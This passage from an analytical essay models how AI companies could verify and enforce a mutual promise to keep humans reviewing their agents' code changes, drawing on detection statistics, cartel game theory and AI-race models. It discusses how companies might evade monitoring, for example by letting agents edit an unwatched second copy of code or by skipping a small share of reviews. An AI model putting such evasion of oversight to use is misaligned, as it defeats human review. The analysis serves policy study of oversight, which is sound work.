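Alder could act sooner, on weaker evidence, by responding whenever it sees three jumps in a row. It would then catch a cheating Birch within a year about 77% of the time. But an honest Birch would also have three jumps in a row at some point in the year about 19% of the time. If Alder responded to that false alarm by dropping its own reviewers, it would end a promise that both sides were keeping.

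The IAEA faces the same choice when its statistical tests suggest that nuclear material is missing. According to the 2001 glossary, it usually sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, to limit how many discrepancies inspectors have to investigate. It plans for either a 90% or a 20% chance of detecting a diversion, depending on how thorough the check needs to be, so it knowingly accepts that some checks would probably miss one. But inspectors can check for a false alarm by measuring the material again, while Alder can't rerun last month to see whether Birch's output would have jumped without a breach.

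If Alder reruns an ordinary statistical test each month and stops at the first alarming result, it will eventually accuse an honest rival by chance. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) develops a test that avoids this. In effect, the observer bets each round that a player has departed from the expected behaviour. If the player hasn't, the observer can't expect to make money, so large winnings are evidence of a departure however often the observer checks.

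Alder's 95% rule limits false alarms in the same way. For the probability of cheating to rise from 10% to above 95%, the evidence has to be 171 times as likely under cheating as under compliance. If Alder's assumptions are right, the chance that this ever happens to an honest Birch is at most 1 in 171, or about 0.6%. Alder has to wait more than two years because the rule allows so few false alarms.

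Small violations take much longer to detect. Gauthier and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected detection time that grows roughly with the inverse square of the violation's size, so halving the violation roughly quadruples the limit. In the example, if Birch cheats more cautiously and jumps happen in 45% of months instead of 60%, the excess over an honest company falls by half. Alder's average wait then rises to more than eight years, even if Alder knows what size of effect to look for. The test by Gauthier and colleagues also assumes that rounds are independent and that the observer sees every player's actions, but Alder doesn't see them all.

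For a rival that can see only output, cautious cheating could therefore go unproven for longer than the promise is likely to matter.

### What could shorten the lag

A report from an employee could save the most time. A reviewer ordered to stop reading knows immediately what has happened and why, so Alder wouldn't have to wait for an effect or work out its cause. But a secret can last for years even when employees know it. Volkswagen's engineers began designing the test-recognition software around 2006, according to the statement of facts the company accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017. In the German wiki case, employees confirmed the story to Reuters, but outsiders had found the edits. Alder should treat a tip from inside Birch as very valuable and silence as only weak evidence of honesty.

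Intelligence agencies probably can't see whether Birch's engineers read code, but they could help with attribution by ruling out other explanations. Harack and colleagues think states can use their own intelligence to follow a rival's activities in broad terms, including its investments in chips and power. Suppose this lets Alder ignore jumps that new chips explain, and that the remaining jumps happen in 50% of cheating months and 15% of honest ones. The average wait to pass 95% then falls from 27–30 months to about 15–19. Knowing about Birch's new models or research methods would shorten the wait further, but Birch guards those more closely than its power supply.

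A monthly headcount would reveal cheating only if Birch had fired its reviewers, and Birch might hide even the firings. The IAEA's list of ways to hide a diversion of nuclear material includes borrowing material from another site during an inspection, and Birch could borrow engineers from another office. Counting staff at every office on the same day would prevent that.

Rivals can't rely on incidents to reveal cheating, because nobody knows when an unreviewed change will cause visible damage, or whether it ever will. News of an incident may also take a long time to reach a rival. Nolan reports that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two. But when OpenAI reported the German wiki incident, the European Commission wouldn't say when the report had arrived. No US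 law required OpenAI to disclose it. And if Birch skipped reviews but no harm resulted, it might have no incident to report.

An incident doesn't prove that review was missing, because careful reviewers also let errors through. Someone would have to investigate, and the company might control the investigation. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. According to Nolan, OpenAI set the terms, limited the review to roughly the week of the breach, and gave the researchers only a few days at its offices. That might be enough to learn how one attack happened, but not whether a company had neglected review for a year.

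Working speed looks like the best signal, provided that someone inside can measure it. An evaluator with live access could record when an agent proposes each change, when a reviewer opens it and when it takes effect, without reading any code. If 1,000 changes a day took effect within seconds of being proposed, no innocent explanation would be plausible, and the evaluator would have both evidence and attribution within a day instead of years.

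Birch could hold each change for 15 minutes without anyone reading it, but its agents would then lose much of the speed that made cheating worthwhile. Birch would do better to let them edit a second copy of the code, which the evaluator isn't monitoring.

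## Can the threat of retaliation hold the promise together?

Catching Birch is useful to Alder only if Alder can do something about it. Alder's simplest response is to stop reviewing its own agents' changes, which removes Birch's speed advantage. If Birch expects this, it may decide that cheating isn't worth it. Whether it is depends on how much Birch gains before Alder responds and how much it loses afterwards. Game theorists have worked out how to compare the two. Much of their work concerns cartels, in which companies agree to keep prices high and each is tempted to undercut the others in secret.

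### How long a lag can the promise survive?

Suppose Alder and Birch face the same prisoner's dilemma every month. They score points for everything they care about, including profit, their place in the race and the safety of their models:

| | Birch reviews | Birch cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Alder reviews | Each gets *R* = 3 | Alder gets *S* = −3, Birch gets *T* |
| Alder cheats | Alder gets *T*, Birch gets *S* = −3 | Each gets *P* = 1 |

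The numbers are invented. *T*, the payoff for cheating alone, has to be more than 3, or neither company would be tempted.

Birch also cares less about later months than about this one. The discount factor, *δ*, is what a point next month is worth as a fraction of a point now. If *δ* is 0.9, a point a year from now is worth 0.9¹², or about 0.28, of a point now.

Alder follows a trigger strategy, which means that it keeps its promise until it sees Birch cheat and then stops reviewing for good. If Birch complies for ever, its total is *R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R* ÷ (1 − *δ*). If it cheats and Alder takes *L* months to respond, Birch gets *T* for *L* months and *P* from then on, which adds up to

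[*T*(1 − *δ*ᴸ) + *Pδ*ᴸ] ÷ (1 − *δ*).

Complying is at least as good as cheating when *R* ≥ *T*(1 − *δ*ᴸ) + *Pδ*ᴸ, or

*δ*ᴸ ≥ (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 4, the right-hand side is 1/3. Since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35 and 0.9¹¹ about 0.31, the promise holds for a lag of up to ten months. With *T* = 8, the right-hand side is 5/7, or about 0.71, and the promise holds only for a lag of up to three months.

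In the earlier attribution example, Alder needed at least eight months to become 95% sure that Birch was cheating. An eight-month lag would be short enough for the threat of retaliation to sustain the promise if *T* is 4, but much too long if *T* is 8. The average wait was 27 to 30 months, however, and a fixed lag of that length would be too long in either case.

These results depend heavily on *δ*, and a company with a *δ* of 0.9 a month would be very impatient by ordinary business standards. At 0.99, the promise would survive 109 months with *T* = 4 and 33 months with *T* = 8. One reason to use a lower figure is that the race may end, and a company that expects to have won by next year won't worry about a threat to stop reviewing then. If Birch values next month at 99% of this one but thinks there is a 9% chance each month that somebody wins for good, its effective discount factor is 0.99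 × 0.91, or about 0.9.

*T* can also change. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984) finds that the temptation to break a price agreement is often greater when demand is high. For Birch, the equivalent might be a new model that gains much more from working unsupervised. If that raised *T* from 4 to 8, a promise that had held despite a six-month lag would no longer hold, even with the same monitoring.

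### What if detection is a matter of chance?

In practice Alder might catch Birch in the first month or not for years. Suppose that in each month of cheating there is a chance *q* that Alder finds out. By cheating for one month, Birch gains *T* − *R*. If Alder catches it, Birch loses *R* − *P* in every later month, which is worth *δ*(*R* − *P*) ÷ (1 − *δ*) today. Cheating doesn't pay if *q* times that loss is at least as big as the gain:

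*q* ≥ (1 − *δ*)(*T* − *R*) ÷ [*δ*(*R* − *P*)].

With *δ* = 0.9, this comes to about 6% a month if *T* = 4 and 28% if *T* = 8. Cheating for longer doesn't help Birch, because it faces the same calculation every month.

A 6% monthly chance means that Alder takes 18 months on average to catch a cheat. This deters Birch because it might lose its reward almost at once, whereas a fixed lag of 18 months wouldn't deter it. The same effect helps a little in the attribution example. At *δ* = 0.9, the uncertain wait there deters Birch about as well as a fixed lag of 20 months, which is still twice as long as the promise can survive with *T* = 4.

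If Birch were openly skipping reviews, an evaluator inside Birch who sampled them at random could easily have more than a 28% chance of detecting it each month. So retaliation can work with imperfect monitoring, but the monitoring has to be better than what Alder can do from outside.

### Why would Birch cheat only a little?

So far Birch has either kept its promise or dropped it completely. Suppose instead that it skips human review for a share *d* of its decisions, gains *d*(*T* − *R*), and has a chance *d*² of getting caught that month. Alder is certain to catch Birch if it skips every review, but has only a 1% chance of catching it if it skips a tenth of them.

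With *T* = 8 and *δ* = 0.9, the gain is 5*d* and the expected loss is 18*d*², so any share below 5/18, or about 28%, is profitable. For a single month of cheating, the most profitable share is half of that, about 14%. If Birch plans to keep cheating until Alder catches it, the best share is slightly lower, about 12%, because cheating less delays detection. At 12%, Alder would take nearly six years on average to find out.

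Birch has been skipping 1,000 reviews a day. That is 10% of the total, so it is close to the best choice for a company in this position. A threat that fully deters Birch from dropping review altogether may do nothing to stop it from skipping this smaller share.

The result depends on the assumption that small defections are disproportionately hard to detect. If the chance of detection were *d* instead, the expected loss would be 18*d*, and no amount of cheating would benefit the cheater. Which assumption is more realistic depends on how Alder detects cheating.

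*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) describes two ways rivals can detect a company that secretly undercuts its cartel's agreed prices. They may hear of a particular price cut. If each cut has a 1% chance of reaching them, the risk of exposure at first rises almost in proportion to the number of cuts, then reaches 63% at 100 cuts and almost 100% at 1,000. If rivals hear of no cuts, they have to infer the cheating from the customers they lose, and a small loss can be hard to distinguish from customers who would have switched anyway.

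Tips from reviewers and random samples of reviews mostly belong to the first kind, since each skipped review is another chance for somebody to notice. Watching Birch's output belongs to the second. The *d*² assumption also agrees with Gauthier and colleagues' result that halving a violation roughly quadruples their upper limit on detection time. If Alder has to rely on output, it should expect Birch to cheat by about as much as the noise will hide.

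### How harsh should the response be?

Noise also means that Alder may punish Birch for something it didn't do. The companies could rely less on punishment by promising less. Stigler thought that a cartel with weak detection had to either set prices only slightly above the competitive level, so that cheating gained little, or limit the agreement to areas it could police. Alder and Birch could similarly promise to review only the most dangerous changes, which would reduce *T* because a company that cheated would save less time. In Stigler's account, the response to a detected price cut is also mild, since the other companies just match it.

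Stigler also found that rivals detect more cheating when they share information. In one example with ten sellers and 100 buyers, a cheating seller could raise its sales by about 50% without making any single rival suspicious. If the nine rivals pooled their records, it could raise them by only about 29% before they became suspicious. Several AI companies could pool what they knew about Birch in the same way.

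Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed why even a cartel whose members never cheat may have price wars. Each company in their model chooses how much to produce and sees the market price, but not what the others produce. A low price may mean that another company has produced too much or that demand is weak. If the price falls below an agreed trigger, all the companies return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then cooperate again.

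When the trigger and the length of the price war are right, nobody gains by cheating, so nobody does. Every price war therefore results from weak demand. The companies know this but have to start one anyway, because if they ignored a low price, cheating would be profitable the next time. Green and Porter thought the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s might fit the model. Estimates for that industry implied roughly one price war a year, lasting ten weeks.

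False alarms are a reason to prefer temporary punishments. Suppose *T* = 4, and a monthly check has a 25% chance of flagging Birch if it cheats and a 2% chance if it doesn't. If Alder responds to a flag by dropping review permanently, two honest companies have a 70% chance of losing the promise within five years. If both companies instead suspend review for three months and then resume it, that is still enough to deter cheating. The temporary suspension preserves about 95% of what the promise would be worth to each company without false alarms, compared with about 85% for the permanent punishment.

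With *T* = 8, even permanent punishment wouldn't make that check strong enough. So the best response is the mildest one that deters, though sometimes no response does.

Green and Porter's approach also requires everyone to see the same signal. All the companies in a market can see the price, but Alder's estimate of the chance that Birch is cheating is private. If Alder suspended review because of that estimate, Birch might think Alder was the one breaking the promise. A published finding by an evaluator would give both companies the same trigger.

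### Can acting more slowly help?

Acting on new evidence as soon as possible isn't always best for Alder. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) studied partners who can't observe each other's effort perfectly. Greater patience helps cooperation whether monitoring is perfect or imperfect. Reporting results sooner also helps when monitoring is perfect, but when it is imperfect and the partners are already patient, reporting the accumulated information sooner makes cooperation harder.

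One reason is that a longer record makes it easier to tell cheating from luck. In the attribution example, if Alder responded to any three jumps in a row, it would catch 77% of cheats within a year but punish 19% of honest companies. If it waited until the end of the year and responded to seven or more jumps, it would catch 67% of cheats and punish only 4% of honest companies. Another reason is that a company can't choose a safe moment to cheat if it doesn't know how much evidence there is against it.

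This is a reason to gather evidence continuously but judge it at fixed intervals, perhaps once a year. It holds only if the rivals are patient. If *δ* is 0.9 a month, a punishment that starts in a year counts for 72% less than one that starts now. Alder also wouldn't need to wait if an evaluator inside Birch found evidence with almost no noise.

*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) turns this choice into two explicit rules. Under both, cooperation ends permanently when a player fails a statistical test. One rule tests continuously and keeps the chance of ever punishing an honest player below a chosen limit, but its guarantee against cheating covers only players who cheat in the same way all the time. Birch might get around it by cheating in some months and not others. The other rule tests separate blocks of time and deters any pattern of cheating, but it doesn't limit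 the chance of a false accusation over the whole agreement. Both rules need patient players who can see one another's actions, though not the plans behind them, but Alder can't see whether Birch's engineers read a change.

### What if the lead outlasts the punishment?

The formulas above assume that Birch's advantage disappears once Alder responds. In a race it may not. Suppose Birch's lead is still worth *b* points a month after both companies have stopped reviewing. It then gets *P* + *b* instead of *P*, and the condition becomes *δ*ᴸ ≥ (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P* − *b*). The longest lag that the promise can survive falls quickly:

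| Value of the lasting lead | *T* = 4, *δ* = 0.9 | *T* = 8, *δ* = 0.9 | *T* = 4, *δ* = 0.99 | *T* = 8, *δ* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 months | 3 months | 109 months | 33 months |
| 1 point a month | 6 months | 1 month | 68 months | 18 months |
| 2 points a month | None | None | None | None |

In the last row, the lead makes up for everything Birch loses when the promise ends, so no lag is short enough to hold the promise together, however patient Birch is.

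In September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh published a model of AI companies in which such a lead arises naturally. Two firms choose how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, a fraction of full speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms are "pacing" if both advance only as fast as safety research does.

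Each firm sees the other's progress only when the other deploys a model, after a lag *L*. A firm that starts racing in secret can therefore build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond. If safe development runs at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5) and the lag is a year, the lead equals six months of full-speed work. The rival can then race too, but both have the same top speed, so it never catches up.

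Whether the firms can sustain pacing depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is low, they gain so much from racing that they can't sustain pacing even with a very short lag. If it is high enough, each firm has its own reason to hold back, and they can sustain pacing however long the lag is. At intermediate risk, they can sustain it only if the lag is below a critical length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could help by shortening or removing the lag.

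The model makes verification easier by assuming that, after the lag, each firm sees exactly what the other did, with no false alarms. It also assumes two profit-maximising firms, no direct cost of development, and safety research that advances at the same rate whatever the firms do.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two countries that agree to pause frontier AI for 36 months. One is six months behind the other. If it secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, which gives the leader that long to find out and restart. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the country that is behind can catch up faster if it cheats later. Its catch-up time falls to 8.6 months if it resumes after one year and 5.7 months if it resumes after two.

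In Gan's model, each country gets 2.5 points if both pause, 3.2 if it gets away with a secret advance, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. With these payoffs, a 32% chance of detection in time is enough to deter cheating. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries have to pay for more monitoring to maintain that chance. After 18.9 months, the monitoring would cost more than either country gains from the pause, so they would no longer agree to it. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

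Gan doesn't present 18.9 months as a forecast, and it shouldn't be read as one. The payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative, and the model assumes that every finding of cheating is true and covers only one round of decisions at a time. Countries that are more alike generally have less time to respond. If they start level and a six-month lead is decisive, as in the earlier breakout example for Alder and Birch, the agreement never becomes supportable at Gan's standard monitoring cost.

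Both papers model the speed at which AI capability advances, and neither models human review. Skipped review is harder to detect. Fudenberg and Koh's firms reveal their capabilities when they deploy a model, but rivals can't tell from a deployed model whether anyone read the code behind it, so the lag in detection has no natural end. Skipping review also brings a smaller gain, which makes the promise easier to hold together. A company that breaks a pause goes from no progress to full speed, while Birch might become only 25% faster. That gain could still grow over time, because agents may benefit more from working alone as they improve. If Birch's gain rose from 25% to 50%, the time it needed for a six-month lead would fall from two years to one.

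### Does it help that both sides can switch back?

Autonomy is a software setting, so cheating is easy but retaliation is fast. Alder might need years to match a secret data centre built by Birch, but if Birch stops reviewing, Alder can do the same that afternoon. From then on Birch is no faster than Alder, and Birch should be less tempted to cheat if it knows this.

Being able to switch back also makes short punishments practical. Alder and Birch could suspend review for three months and then start again, if they had kept their reviewers. States that abandoned an arms agreement and built new weapons would find it much harder to return to where they were.

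But switching off review doesn't give Alder back the time it has lost. If Birch works 25% faster for eight months before Alder responds, it is two months ahead. Alder then speeds up by the same 25% and stays two months behind. If Alder takes 27 months to respond, the lead is almost seven months, more than the six that the breakout example treated as decisive.

Neither company can see the other resume reviewing, either. If Alder needed two years to become confident that Birch had stopped, it may need about as long to become confident that Birch has started again. Resuming review also leaves the unreviewed code in place. After eight months of skipping 1,000 reviews a day, Birch would have about 240,000 changes that nobody had read, and perhaps models trained with them.

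The speed of retaliation therefore helps most when detection is also fast. When detection is slow, it mainly stops a lead from growing.

### Would Alder carry out its threat?

Birch has no reason to fear a punishment that Alder would rather not impose. But Alder's threat to stop reviewing too is credible in the payoff table, because once Birch has stopped, Alder gets −3 a month if it keeps reviewing and 1 if it stops.

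There is also some evidence that people respond this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a game in which 338 participants, in pairs, repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was 50% faster but could make the winner lose the prize. People were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and also when they were behind. These findings come from exploratory analyses, after the preregistered hypotheses weren't supported. Participants could also see what their opponents had chosen, which Alder can't do.

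But Alder's payoffs may differ from those in the table. Suppose unreviewed code is so dangerous that Alder would get −5 if both companies stopped reviewing. Alder would then prefer to keep reviewing alone and get −3, so Birch could cheat without fear of retaliation. This is the game of chicken, in which the more reckless player wins if the other backs down.

In Gan's model, a threat to restart is credible only if the strategic position a country would recover, allowing for the chance of catastrophe, is worth more than the extra cost and the extra risk to everything else it values. With the illustrative payoffs, the benefit is 1.2 and the cost 0.8, so the threat is credible. Gan also tests the much higher risks in the scenario the model is based on, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, a country would rather let its rival go ahead than join the race. The threat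 becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. At the standard monitoring cost, the agreement can last only until month 10.4.

Fudenberg and Koh find the opposite, that a high enough risk makes cooperation easier. The results differ because, at high risk in their model, a firm prefers not to race even if nobody will punish it, so cooperation doesn't need a threat. In Gan's high-risk case, a firm is still tempted to go ahead alone, but retaliating by doing the same is too dangerous. Human review could resemble either case. If Birch believes that unreviewed changes could ruin its own models, it will keep reviewing whatever Alder does. If Birch believes that its agents are safe and Alder doesn't, Alder's caution strengthens Birch's position.

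The threat may be unwise even if it is credible. Alder wanted a person to read the changes because agents make mistakes and may cause harm. If Alder stops these reviews, it exposes its own customers and the public to that harm, while Birch loses only its speed advantage. A false alarm would leave two honest companies both running unsupervised agents.

Alder could reduce this damage by retaliating in proportion. If Birch skips 10% of its reviews, Alder could skip the same share, starting with the least dangerous changes. This would also do less harm if Alder were mistaken, but it would deter Birch less, and Alder would rarely know what share Birch had skipped.

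The punishment is also hard to limit to the company that cheated. The cartel in Green and Porter's model can't punish only the cheat, because a price war hurts every member. If five AI companies had made the promise and Alder dropped its reviewers to retaliate against Birch, the other three would fall behind too, which would give them a reason to drop theirs.

### Are there better penalties?

Cartels that could operate legally had another method, which Stigler considered ideal where it worked. They fixed each member's share of the market, inspected output, and redistributed gains and losses when members departed from their quotas, so a company had nothing to gain by secretly cutting prices. Stigler made an exception for cases where inspection is costly or ineffective, "as with services", and human review is more like a service than a physical good.

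Alder and Birch could still agree on penalties that leave their reviewers in place, such as a pause in training new models. If Birch cheated its way to a two-month lead, a two-month pause would let Alder catch up. To deter cheating, the pause would have to be longer than the lead, because Birch won't always get caught. If Birch has a 50% chance of escaping detection, the pause should be at least four months. Inspectors can check that a data centre is idle, so the penalty would be easier to verify than the promise it enforces.

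Each company could also put down a deposit that it forfeits if an evaluator finds that it has cheated. Suppose the deposit is equivalent to 36 points, or a year's worth of the reward for mutual compliance. In the example with *T* = 8 and a *d*² chance of detection, permanent retaliation alone left any share of cheating below 28% profitable. The deposit alone would lower that limit to about 15%, even if Alder never dropped a reviewer, and the two penalties together would lower it to about 10%.

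A larger deposit would lower the share further but never to zero, because the chance of detection shrinks faster than the gain as the share falls. It would also increase an honest company's losses from false alarms. With a deposit of 36 points, an honest company that the evaluator wrongly accused in 2% of months would lose about 0.7 points a month on average, a third of what it gained from the promise.

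The companies would also have to decide who receives a forfeited deposit. If Birch's deposit went to Alder, Alder would profit from falsely accusing Birch. It would be safer to give the money to somebody outside the race and let the evaluator decide whether Birch had broken its promise.
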